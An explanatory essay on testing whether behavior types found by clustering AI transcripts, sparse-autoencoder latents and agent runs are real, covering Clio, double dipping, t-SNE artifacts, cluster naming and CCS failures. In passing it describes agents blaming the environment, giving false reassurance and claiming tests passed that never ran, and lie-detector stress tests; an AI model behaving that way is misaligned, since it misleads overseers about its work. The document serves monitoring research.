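# Testing whether behavior types found by unsupervised analysis of AI models are real

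## What is a behavior type found without labels, and what would make it real?

Companies that run AI models and researchers who study them collect more transcripts than people can read. Some use unsupervised analysis, in which an algorithm groups similar cases without a list of categories, and a person or a language model then names the groups. Some of the names describe behavior that nobody had defined in advance. Such a group is a *candidate type*, a suggested behavior category that nobody has tested yet. Some candidate types turn out to be real. Others are *artifacts*, groups that result from the method, the sampling or a surface feature such as length rather than from the behavior they are named after.

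In autumn 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had to decide how to respond to a behavior type found without labels. Its analysis system, Clio, had grouped a large number of conversations in which users on many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. If one operation was running all the accounts to produce spam, the rules called for removing them all. If the accounts belonged to unconnected people doing similar work, a ban would have removed ordinary customers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, report that staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. The cluster had raised the suspicion, but staff had to examine the accounts to confirm it. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company's plain-language account of the system, adds that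 Anthropic takes no automated enforcement action based on Clio's output.

### How Clio makes its groups

Clio first has a small Claude model read each conversation and write a brief answer to a fixed question, usually about what the user wanted done. For example, one user in WildChat, a public collection of chat transcripts, asked in broken English how to reduce GPU use while fine-tuning a language model, and the model summarized this as a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption. Another model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so their points are close together.

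An algorithm called *k-means* does the grouping. The analyst picks a number k. The algorithm places k centers among the points, assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description. Further rounds group the clusters into broader ones. The GPU question ended up under "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation", which seems to fit.

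Two of the analyst's choices strongly affect the clusters. The first is the question used to produce the summaries. If it asks for the topic, the GPU request lands near other GPU requests. If it asks for the user's prompting style, the same request might land near other hurried one-liners on any subject. The second choice is k, the number of clusters, which Tamkin and colleagues adjust to the size of the dataset and which can run to many thousands. K-means returns k groups whatever the data look like. The Clio team describes its data as "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", with no clean gaps between them. K-means still assigns each conversation to exactly one cluster, so a boundary may separate conversations that are very similar.

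The names can also be a poor match for what users asked. Another WildChat user asked why a crew in the video game Roblox would play ranked matches when the top crews were online. That question falls under "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies" one level up the hierarchy.

The team estimates that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Candidate types are therefore cheap to produce, and the expense is in testing which ones are real.

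### Grouping activations and agent runs

Text summaries are only one thing to cluster. When a language model reads a text, it computes a list of numbers at every token (a word or piece of a word); these are its activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each such list $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

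Each entry of $a$ is a *latent*. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) writes the quantity that training minimizes as $\|\hat{x}-x\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_0$. The first term measures the reconstruction error, the second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one is penalized. Because only a few latents may be active at once, many of them come to activate on something a person can recognize, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran documents through the model Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents. To label a latent, they showed a language model ten phrases that activated it and ten that did not. For each document they kept the highest value that each latent reached anywhere in the text, and they clustered documents by the overlap in their active latents. They also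 compared models by counting how often each latent appeared in the models' answers. This comparison produced a candidate type for Grok-4, which is clarifying ambiguities in the question. Grok-4 did this more often than nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points when a judge model checked the answers. The latents came from Llama's activations, so they describe Grok's text and not its internals. Others apply SAEs to the activations of the model under study. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains a deliberately small SAE on the activations of whole sentences, so that each latent acts as a type of reasoning step. The number of latents then sets the number of types, as k does.

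An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, and its *trajectory* is the ordered record of reasoning, actions and tool results in one run. The simplest version of the system in Dar's *Taxi* (2026) embeds every step of every trajectory, clusters the steps with k-means, and has a language model name each cluster from a small sample. Each run becomes a sequence of cluster labels, so an analyst can count which kinds of step follow which. Dar notes that long blocks of code inside a step can obscure whatever the analyst cares about, and that an old set of clusters can fit new behavior badly. *Divergent Paths* (2026) makes a separate set of states for each task using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that leaves stray points unassigned, and puts those points in one additional outlier state. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses 16 features instead of text embeddings to describe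 126 pairings of an agent framework with a language model. The features include which actions the runs contain, when they occur and how errors spread. The paper takes the median over hundreds of runs, so each of its types describes a pairing and need not fit any single run.

### What a 94% score measures

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio extensively. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

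The best-known figure for Clio comes from a test on synthetic chats whose topics were already known. The team chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower subtopics and then 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the chats without the list of topics, then was given the list and assigned each small cluster to the topic that fit best. The assigned topic matched the original for 94% of the chats, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a parallel set of 19,488 chats about illegal or unethical matters, with 18 topics, the figure was 84%. The team attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlapping topics.

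This is good evidence that summarizing, embedding and clustering preserve groups that already exist. It is much weaker evidence that a new cluster in real traffic reflects a real group. Every synthetic chat had a true topic, so the test could not show how often the pipeline produces a group where none exists. The test also gave Clio the correct topic names in the last step. When Clio built the upper levels without them, the results were sensible but rougher, and a good part of the geopolitics chats went into a cluster about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

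Finding topics is also different from finding behaviors. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from records of deployed agents, follows Clio's method to sort 20,000 agent sessions by domain and task. But the undesirable behaviors it tests for include "Blaming the environment", where an agent doesn't recognize that its own changes caused a failure, and "False reassurance", where it plays down a remaining risk. A summary of what the user wanted will usually omit these behaviors, so a pipeline could recover every planted topic and still miss all of them. Tamkin and colleagues themselves call Clio's outputs "preliminary" and ask for further validation before anyone bases a decision on them.

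### Three claims inside the word "real"

Calling a candidate type real can mean that it recurs, that it carries information about outcomes, or that it changes when someone changes its supposed cause. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

To show that a type recurs, an analyst has to find it again in *held-out data*, cases set aside before discovery and used only for testing. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Chang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) recommends splitting the data before any other step, even cleaning. Unsupervised analysis lacks the right answers that ordinary machine learning uses to score a model, and often there is no agreed picture of what the results would look like if the data held nothing of interest, so a bad early decision can go unnoticed. The analyst also needs a way to recognize the type in the held-out data, which a *frozen definition*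 provides. This is a written rule, or a prompt for a *grader* (a language model that decides whether a case belongs to the type), that nobody may change after seeing the test data.

The claim about information concerns a *held-out outcome*, a variable such as task success that was not used to form the type. Keeping it out can require removing part of the data. *Divergent Paths*, for example, drops the last step of every run on AgentClinic, a test in which agents diagnose patients, because that step contains the diagnosis, which reveals the grade.

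AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well a type predicts an outcome. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a grader scores how strongly each of five agent runs shows the candidate type. The two failed runs get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three successful ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failed and a successful run (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

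A figure like 0.83 means little by itself, though, because the failed runs may simply have been longer. The useful test compares two predictions on fresh runs, one from length alone and one from length and the type together. If the second is no more accurate, the type adds nothing to what the token count already predicts.

The causal claim needs an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the environment, the prompt, the training data or the activations to see whether the behavior changes too. Jiang and colleagues found that Tulu-3, an openly released model, had learned from its training data to add the phrase "I hope it is correct" when a math problem came in a particular format. One intervention would be to give the model the same problems without that formatting and see whether the phrase goes away.

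A type can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Tulu-3 phrase would probably recur in any new batch of problems in that format and would probably disappear if the format changed, yet it could still be useless for judging whether the answer is right. Another candidate type, in which an agent keeps retrying the same action, may predict failure very well, but perhaps only because hard tasks cause both the retries and the failures. Task difficulty is then a *confound*, a third factor that produces the association, and telling the agent to stop retrying would leave its success rate about the same.

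A real behavior type can fail to recur in later data. Once Anthropic had removed the keyword accounts, their cluster should have disappeared, and its absence would have been no reason to doubt that the operation had existed. Recurrence is also ambiguous, because a cluster of very long answers will come back in every sample as long as some answers are very long. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* makes the general point about psychological measurement: "Without valid measures even replicable results are uninformative."

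### Two views of what makes a category real

The three claims don't settle how much testing a type must pass to count as real, and people who study classification disagree about this.

On one view, the question has no answer until someone states a purpose. In *Clustering*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and how they will use it, and that the search for a best method across all domains is hopeless. Clio is a strong example. Tamkin and colleagues clustered conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, and looked for clusters that another model rated as harmless. One consisted of people asking for help with their résumés, which the classifiers may have flagged because résumés are full of personal details. The cluster exposed a fault in the classifiers, and would have done so even with a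 somewhat different border, so it would be odd to ask whether "résumé advice" is a true division of human conversation. A team that wanted to cut computing costs could divide the same traffic differently and be just as right. The continuous manifold is not a problem on this view either, because dividing a continuous range into types can still be useful.

On the other view, a kind is real if its properties tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed this in the late 1980s and called such kinds homeostatic property clusters. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) report in *Scientific kinds* that this is becoming the received view in the philosophy of science. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson argues that the underlying disease process is a mechanism that makes symptoms, biological signs, prognosis and response to treatment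 go together. A doctor who recognizes a disease from its symptoms can therefore expect a certain course and choose a treatment, without having observed the course or the treatment's effect in that patient. For a hypothetical AI example, suppose training had rewarded coding agents for closing a session quickly. Agents that blame the environment for their own errors should then also tend to give up on errors they could fix and claim that tests passed when they never ran them. All three behaviors should become rarer once the reward is removed. A category based on such a mechanism would support these predictions, which a list of similar transcripts alone could not.

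The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) reached a related position in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, starting from the practical question of what justifies saying that a test measures anxiety when no single observation is anxiety itself. They answered that the construct must belong to a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to things one can observe. One of their examples also applies to naming clusters. An investigator finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities rise and fall together, and decides that the common factor is skill with words. The finding that low scorers also misread complicated directions fits this interpretation. But then a block-design test with instructions in pantomime is found to depend heavily on the same factor, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation.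 A language model that titles a cluster from a sample takes the same risk, because it picks one property that the sample shares, and the title implies that new cases with this property will behave like the old ones.

The network can also connect cases that no surface description would group together. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire scale first built using patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high on it, and so did professional actors. Clinicians with a rough theory of the trait could predict both results.

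Both views face objections. Ereshefsky and Reydon object that Boyd's account leaves out many kinds, and Magnus (2014) argues in *NK≠HPC* that property clusters are how some natural kinds arise but should not define what a natural kind is. A missing mechanism is therefore a poor reason to reject a type that keeps proving useful. But usefulness is specific to a task. The résumé cluster helped correct one set of classifiers in 2024, which is no reason to expect it to help with the next model.

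Cronbach and Meehl allow for both. They remark that an employer need not care whether an applicant can manipulate blocks, so long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. A monitoring team that only wants to know which runs to read first is in the same position, so a type is good enough if it predicts trouble better than run length does. If the team plans to retrain the model to remove the behavior, it is relying on a guess about the cause, and a high AUROC does not show whether that guess is right.

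## How can clustering produce convincing types that are not there?

A clustering algorithm will divide data that contain only one group, even random numbers, and an ordinary significance test will then show a very large difference between the clusters.

Take 200 draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is one group here by construction. Cut it at zero and call the halves "low" and "high". (K-means with two clusters would put its boundary in nearly the same place.) The positive half of the curve has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-2/\pi} \approx 0.603$. The negative half mirrors it, so the group means come out at about -0.80 and +0.80. A t-test divides the gap between two means by the size of gap that sampling noise typically produces. With about 100 draws on each side,

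$$t \approx \frac{0.798-(-0.798)}{0.603\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}}} \approx 18.7$$

Analysts usually treat a value beyond 2 as significant. If someone had chosen the groups without looking at the numbers, a value of 18.7 would practically never occur by chance. But here, splitting the numbers at zero created the difference between the groups, since every number above zero is larger than every number below it.

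Collecting new cases doesn't help show whether the types are real. Another 200 numbers, cut the same way, again give means of about -0.80 and +0.80 and a t-value of about 18.7, as would further samples of the same size.

Comparing the groups on a variable that played no part in the cut does help. Suppose each draw comes with a second random number, unrelated to the first. Its averages in the low and high groups differ only by chance, and the t-value for that difference lands between -2 and 2 about 95% of the time. If the second variable differs by more than chance would explain, the cut carries some information, but there may still be only one group. For example, splitting adults at the average height gives two groups that also differ in average weight, but this doesn't show that humans come in two types.

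The same thing happens when an analyst clusters transcripts by their embeddings and then notices that one cluster contains far more apologies than another. The embeddings were computed from text that included the apologies, so the clustering may have sorted on them. A difference in how many users came back the next day would be new information, because the text did not record whether they did.

### Double dipping and two remedies

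In statistics, *double dipping* means using the same data to form groups and then to test whether the groups differ. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 100 points in two dimensions, all from one distribution, and had an algorithm sort them into three clusters. They then tested a randomly chosen pair of clusters for a difference in means. Across 2,000 such datasets, the p-values (the chance of a gap at least as large if the true means were equal) were far too small.

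They also tried to fix this by clustering half of the points, assigning each remaining point to a cluster based on its three nearest neighbors, and running the test only on the second half. The p-values were still far too small because, as with the cut at zero, each point's label depends on its location, so the groups must differ in location.

Gao and colleagues propose selective inference as a remedy. An ordinary test calculates how often a gap this large would arise between two groups with equal true means. Selective inference calculates how often it would arise among only those datasets in which the algorithm returns exactly these two clusters. Gao and colleagues slide the two clusters toward each other or apart, hold everything else fixed, and record the separations at which the algorithm still finds them. In one of their examples, the cluster centers were 4 units apart, and the algorithm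 kept finding the clusters down to a separation of 2.8. The p-value is the chance of a gap of at least 4 given a gap of at least 2.8. Smaller gaps are excluded because the algorithm would not have returned those clusters, so nobody would have tested them. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the approach to k-means, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering so that valid p-values are available for any rule for merging clusters.

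Gao and colleagues' basic model assumes independent, normally distributed observations, with features that are uncorrelated and share one known variance. The extra conditioning can also make the test less likely to detect a difference that exists. A small p-value shows only that the true means differ. Two neighboring stretches of a continuous range also have different true means, so even a valid test does not establish a gap between types.

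Data thinning is the other remedy. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, split every single observation into two independent parts, so that an analyst can cluster on one part and test on the other. For the 200 normal draws the recipe is short. Halve each number $x$, draw some random noise $e$ with standard deviation 0.5, and set

$$x^{(1)} = \tfrac{x}{2} + e, \qquad x^{(2)} = \tfrac{x}{2} - e$$

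The shared half makes the two parts rise and fall together, while the noise pushes them in opposite directions. At exactly this amount of noise the two effects cancel, so splitting the data at zero on $x^{(1)}$ leaves no gap between the resulting groups in $x^{(2)}$. If the data had contained two real groups, some of the difference between them would have remained in both parts.

Adding exactly the right amount of noise requires knowing the variance. With too little noise, the two parts stay positively correlated and the artifact carries over from one to the other. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is circular when real clusters may exist, because the method needs the variance within each cluster and the analyst doesn't yet know the clusters. Suppose two equally large true groups are centered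 at -2 and +2, each with variance 1, so the whole dataset has variance 5. An analyst who thins with 5 instead of 1 adds too much noise, and within each true group the two parts end up with a correlation of about -0.67. If the algorithm then wrongly splits one true group in two, the test will find a difference between the pieces.

Thinning also requires knowing which family of distributions the data come from. Neufeld and colleagues cover normally distributed data and several kinds of counts, but their method cannot split a yes/no feature such as whether an agent apologized. Embeddings consist of hundreds of correlated numbers, and there is no particular reason to expect these to be normally distributed. Both remedies are therefore hard to defend for transcripts, and it is usually safer to test the clusters against a variable left out of the clustering.

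### Islands on a two-dimensional map

Many researchers judge clusters by eye from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. These plots often show neatly separated groups of points.

For every point $i$, t-SNE turns the distances $d_{ij}$ to the other points into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

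Close neighbors get large shares. The scale $\sigma_i$ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbors that get a significant share. The algorithm then moves the points on the page until the distances between them give similar shares.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds on a property of this formula. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose points in the same group are 1 unit apart and points in different groups are 2 units apart. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes those distances to about 10.05 and 10.20. All the points are now almost equally far apart, but t-SNE draws the same islands as before.

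To measure how much separation has gone, Bergam and colleagues use the *silhouette score*. For a point $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score runs from -1 to 1, and a dataset's score is the average over its points. In the example, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.015 while the map stays the same. Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that even a perfectly separated map can come from data whose silhouette score is arbitrarily close to zero. They also made a set of 200 points whose distances were all within about 1% of each other, and got very different maps by varying those differences.

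Datasets that were not constructed to mislead can also produce false groups. Lötsch and Ultsch (2019), in *Current Projection Methods-Induced Biases at Subgroup Detection for Machine-Learning Based Data-Analysis*, spaced 4,002 points evenly over a sphere and ran t-SNE eight times, changing only the random seed. Some of the maps showed clearly separated regions, and different runs suggested different numbers of groups. A very high perplexity of 2,000 removed the false groups. But the same setting gave the wrong picture for two interlocked rings, a dataset that does have two groups, so an analyst would have to know how the data are grouped before choosing the right setting.

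UMAP belongs to the same family. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) traces the false clusters to breaks in the mapping. Both methods place points by optimization rather than by a continuous formula, so points that are close together in the data can be plotted far apart. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, has no such breaks.

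In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) argue that the criticism goes too far, answering a paper that had called such maps of single-cell data "specious". They agree that the maps do not preserve distances, but show that they keep enough of the neighborhoods and known classes to be useful to biologists. Bergam and colleagues also cite proofs that well-separated clusters appear as islands. An island is therefore a decent reason to read the transcripts in it. To judge whether it is separate from its surroundings, an analyst must return to the original embeddings, and even there a score needs something to compare it with, since the two halves of the normal draws have a silhouette score of about 0.55.

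### Names for arbitrary groups

A name from a language model makes a cluster much more persuasive, and a sensible name is easy to get. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, tested this with 38,639 short Twitter biographies. They grouped the biographies using three clustering methods, and also assigned them at random to ten groups. Thirty-nine human reviewers saw the ten most frequent words and 20 sample biographies from each group and tried to name it. ChatGPT did the same task 39 times and was told to answer "None" if a group looked like a random mixture.

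The random groups of biographies did surprisingly well. Reviewers rated their top words as fitting together well. Miller and Alexander measured how consistently people or ChatGPT named a group by how often the most common word appeared across the 39 names, and with ChatGPT the random groups scored high in absolute terms. They did so because every biography belonged to someone who had mentioned Donald Trump over two days in September 2020, so a name like "political" was accurate for every group, random or not. Comparing the groups with one another did reveal the random ones, because their names were less distinctive and almost no words were unusually common in them.

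Random groups of cases from a more varied collection would presumably be harder to name. But monitoring teams often cluster material that someone has already filtered, such as flagged conversations or coding sessions, where a shared theme is just as likely to make any handful of cases easy to name.

A stricter check is whether the description picks out new cases. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) used this check to compare models before and after a change. For each set of related prompts, a language model typically read 20 pairs of responses and wrote one sentence on how the two models differed. A second language model then scored responses to new prompts against that sentence, without being told which model had produced each response. New text is a fair test here, unlike in the example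 with the cut at zero, because which model wrote a response does not depend on any clustering.

The describing model writes a plausible sentence whether or not the description passes. For a version of the model with a few edited facts, it described each of 135 sets of prompts about personality and opinions, and on average only 41 descriptions passed. Those that passed had an average AUROC of 0.63, not far above guessing. For a model retrained on long reasoning traces, a much broader change, 108 passed.

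Even a description that passes can be wrong about the behavior. In another experiment, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and checked whether the descriptions named it. About a third did not, and usually described a related but vaguer trait. The descriptions that named the persona averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on new prompts of the same kind, but those that missed it still averaged 0.90, so a monitoring team that saw only that score would have no reason to doubt them.

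### "Good reasoning" that was mostly visible in the text

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues ran into several of these problems in a small study, *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026), and, unusually, reported all of them. They wanted to find SAE latents that mark good reasoning without paying anyone to label it. They started from a public pool of answers produced during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between -1 and 3. They called answers with a reward of at least 2.0 "good" and those with at most 0.5 "bad", and discarded very short, repetitive or incoherent ones, which left 1,000 of each. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed these answers.

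With all the latents included, the good and bad answers did not separate, and the silhouette score was 0.005. So Nagilla and colleagues kept only the latents that each separated the two classes with a silhouette score above 0.1, and made a UMAP plot of those. The result was two clean clusters and a score of 0.79.

Selecting features this way can make two classes look different when they are not. If all 16,384 latents were independent random noise, and each class had 1,000 cases, about 44 latents would still differ between the classes by more than three standard errors. The sum of those 44, with signs flipped so that they all favor the good class, would separate good from bad answers with an AUROC of about 0.75 on the same answers, but only 0.5 on new ones.

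Luck of that kind probably doesn't explain the 0.79, since a silhouette score of 0.1 for a single latent is a far stricter cutoff than three standard errors. But the score still describes a few hand-picked latents, not how the model represents reasoning in general. The SAE had also trained on the same answers it then had to separate. When Nagilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with an existing SAE trained on ordinary text, no latent scored above 0.059, and a map of its 50 most different latents scored 0.02. They conclude that the 0.79 comes from fitting this particular dataset. Training on any mathematical answers, without sorting them by reward, might also have produced similar latents, but they say they have not yet tested this.

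One check on what the selected latents were picking up was how well good and bad answers could be told apart without looking inside the model. A classifier that used only weighted counts of words and short phrases in the answers reached an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out data. A classifier that used only three structural cues (the answer's length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer) reached 0.70. A box appeared in 99% of the good answers and 69% of the bad ones, and the reasoning section was closed in all of the good answers and 83% of the bad ones. The box alone would give an AUROC of 0.65.

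Nagilla and colleagues read this as evidence that the separation mostly reflects *solution completeness*, meaning whether the model produced a finished, well-formed answer. That is plausible, since an answer that stops before its conclusion is unlikely to get a high reward, but the numbers support a slightly weaker claim. The figure for the three cues has an uncertainty of ±0.20, and the word-count classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed the tokens that mark answers and structure. The rest of the wording must therefore differ too, and some of that difference could come from better reasoning. The controls do show that the two classes can be told apart without the model's activations, and that it would have been a mistake to call the latents "reasoning features" because of the 0.79.

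### Looking for truth and finding Alice

The best-known failure of this kind is a few years older. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find out what a language model takes to be true without giving it any true or false labels. The researcher feeds the model each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations. A simple classifier then learns to give each version a probability, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that make this quantity small:

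$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes the classifier when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes it for giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a classifier can get a perfect score by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The first term of the loss is then $[h-h]^2 = 0$, and the second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier,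 so they tested that separately.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested whether unsupervised methods could recover whether a movie review was positive when each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) often learned to distinguish the two words instead, as did k-means with two clusters and a method based on PCA, and accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned a character, Alice, and her randomly assigned opinion of the review. The methods then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

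In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to pick the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS classifiers, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. Varma (2024), in a talk also titled *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, concludes that many features satisfy such consistency checks and that researchers need to look for other ways truth might differ from those features.

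Farquhar and colleagues note in a footnote that the classifier that seems to track Alice's opinion may only be detecting whether the prompt contains the same word twice ("positive" or "negative") or one of each. Both explanations fit their results equally well, so the label "Alice's opinion" is uncertain even though they planted that candidate type themselves.

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) also argues that any yes/no variable should pass the consistency check, and finds that CCS does not reliably reach a good solution across nine datasets. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on math problems where the model had to recognize the correct solution. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one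 of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This pattern fits the idea that these methods pick out whatever is most prominent to the model. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining many classifiers helped in some cases, but no method was reliable in all of them.

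Labeling the data does not automatically solve this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data in which every false statement came with one kind of system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) and every true statement with another. A classifier trained on such data may have learned to recognize the instructions rather than the false statements. Several earlier lie detectors used data with this flaw, according to the study. To address it, the study put true and false answers under the same system prompt and tested whether the detector could still tell them apart.

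### Controls to run on a new cluster

Most of these mistakes would have come to light through cheap comparisons that a team can run before spending money on anything else.

The cheapest one uses surface cues. The team lists whatever it can count without understanding the transcript, such as length, language, source, the presence of code, the system prompt or the agent framework, and fits a simple classifier that predicts cluster membership from those cues alone. If the classifier does nearly as well as the full method, the cluster may be little more than the cues. A classifier based on words is harder to interpret, because real behaviors also have a vocabulary. An agent that plays down risks will use phrases like "should be fine", and a word counter that catches them is no argument against the type. Matching is more informative. About 990 of the good answers and 690 of the bad ones in Nagilla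 and colleagues' data contained a boxed result, so one could compare only those, at similar lengths, and see whether the latents still separate them. (Even then, harder problems might account for what remained.)

Running the method on shuffled data shows what scores it gives when there are no types to find. One version shuffles each feature separately across the cases, which preserves the feature's own distribution but breaks its links to the others. The team then reruns the whole analysis, including any feature selection and any map, and compares the scores. This test can be too easy to pass. If two features are strongly correlated, the real data form a long, thin cloud, while the shuffled data form a round one. Cutting the long cloud in half gives a better silhouette score, even though each cloud contains only one group. A stricter test compares the real data with artificial data drawn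 from a single normal distribution with the same means and correlations.

When the groups come from a label such as reward, the team should shuffle the labels and repeat the training and selection. With the 16,384 noise latents, shuffled labels would give an AUROC of about 0.75 again, and it would be obvious that the original 0.75 meant nothing. Nagilla and colleagues' controls do not include this one. (SAE latents also need random baselines of their own.)

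To test the names, the team can mix the real clusters with random groups of the same sizes, drawn from the same pool of transcripts, and give them all to the naming model with the same prompt. A grader that doesn't know which groups are real should then use each title to pick out the group's members among transcripts the naming model never saw. Asking people whether the titles sound right is not enough, given the results for Miller and Alexander's random groups. A title like "user asks for help with code" will fail the grader's test for a random group of coding sessions, because it fits sessions outside the group equally well. If the real clusters' titles do no better than the random groups' titles, they describe the pool rather than the clusters. Better results would show that the clusters have recognizable content, though that content may be a topic or a format rather than the behavior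 in the title.

Clusters can reflect the source or topic of the text rather than the model's behavior, which is why it helps to repeat the clustering within one topic. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) clustered summaries of bills in the US Congress together with senators' tweets, and some clusters consisted almost entirely of one source, even where both sources covered the same subject, such as immigration. A candidate type found in a mixture of coding, tutoring and customer service sessions may likewise consist of little more than the coding sessions. If it is a way of behaving, at least some trace of it should appear when the team clusters only the coding sessions, and then only the tutoring sessions. A real type can still fail this test, because the samples are smaller and some behaviors occur in only one kind of task.

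If there are too few cases per topic, the team can try to remove the topic from the embeddings instead. *The Medium Is Not the Message* removed information about each text's source by deleting the directions in the embeddings that predicted it, and the clusters became more balanced and still made sense. This method needs source labels, which most teams have. Removal without labels is much less certain to work. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) finds that no single measure can establish that the removal succeeded. A simple classifier may fail to recover the unwanted information while a more flexible one still finds it, and the process may also have removed some of the wanted meaning.

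## Does the same type come back in new data?

A candidate type that has passed these controls still comes from a single batch of data. Suppose a team clusters its coding agents' runs from March and finds a group in which the agent keeps repeating a failed command. The team can look for this type in other runs in three ways, and each catches a different mistake.

Researchers can fix a written definition of the type, such as "the agent repeats a failed command unchanged at least twice", and have a grader apply it to held-out runs. This catches a description that fits only the few transcripts read by the model that named the type. It can't show that the matching runs form a distinct group, because a grader will find matches for almost any definition, including "the run is longer than average".

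The team can also cluster the held-out runs from scratch and check whether one of the new clusters contains roughly the runs that fit the definition. This catches groups whose borders depended on the March sample or on where the k-means centers started.

Finally, a study can repeat the analysis with another embedding model, naming model or AI model, or on runs from another month. This catches types that depend on one tool or period, such as a cluster that exists only because one embedding model puts all error messages close together. Chang and colleagues recommend varying the preprocessing, the method and its settings, because a true finding should generally show up under many of them. This expectation is reasonable, but two embedding models may agree on a false type because both respond to length, and only one of them may detect a real behavior.

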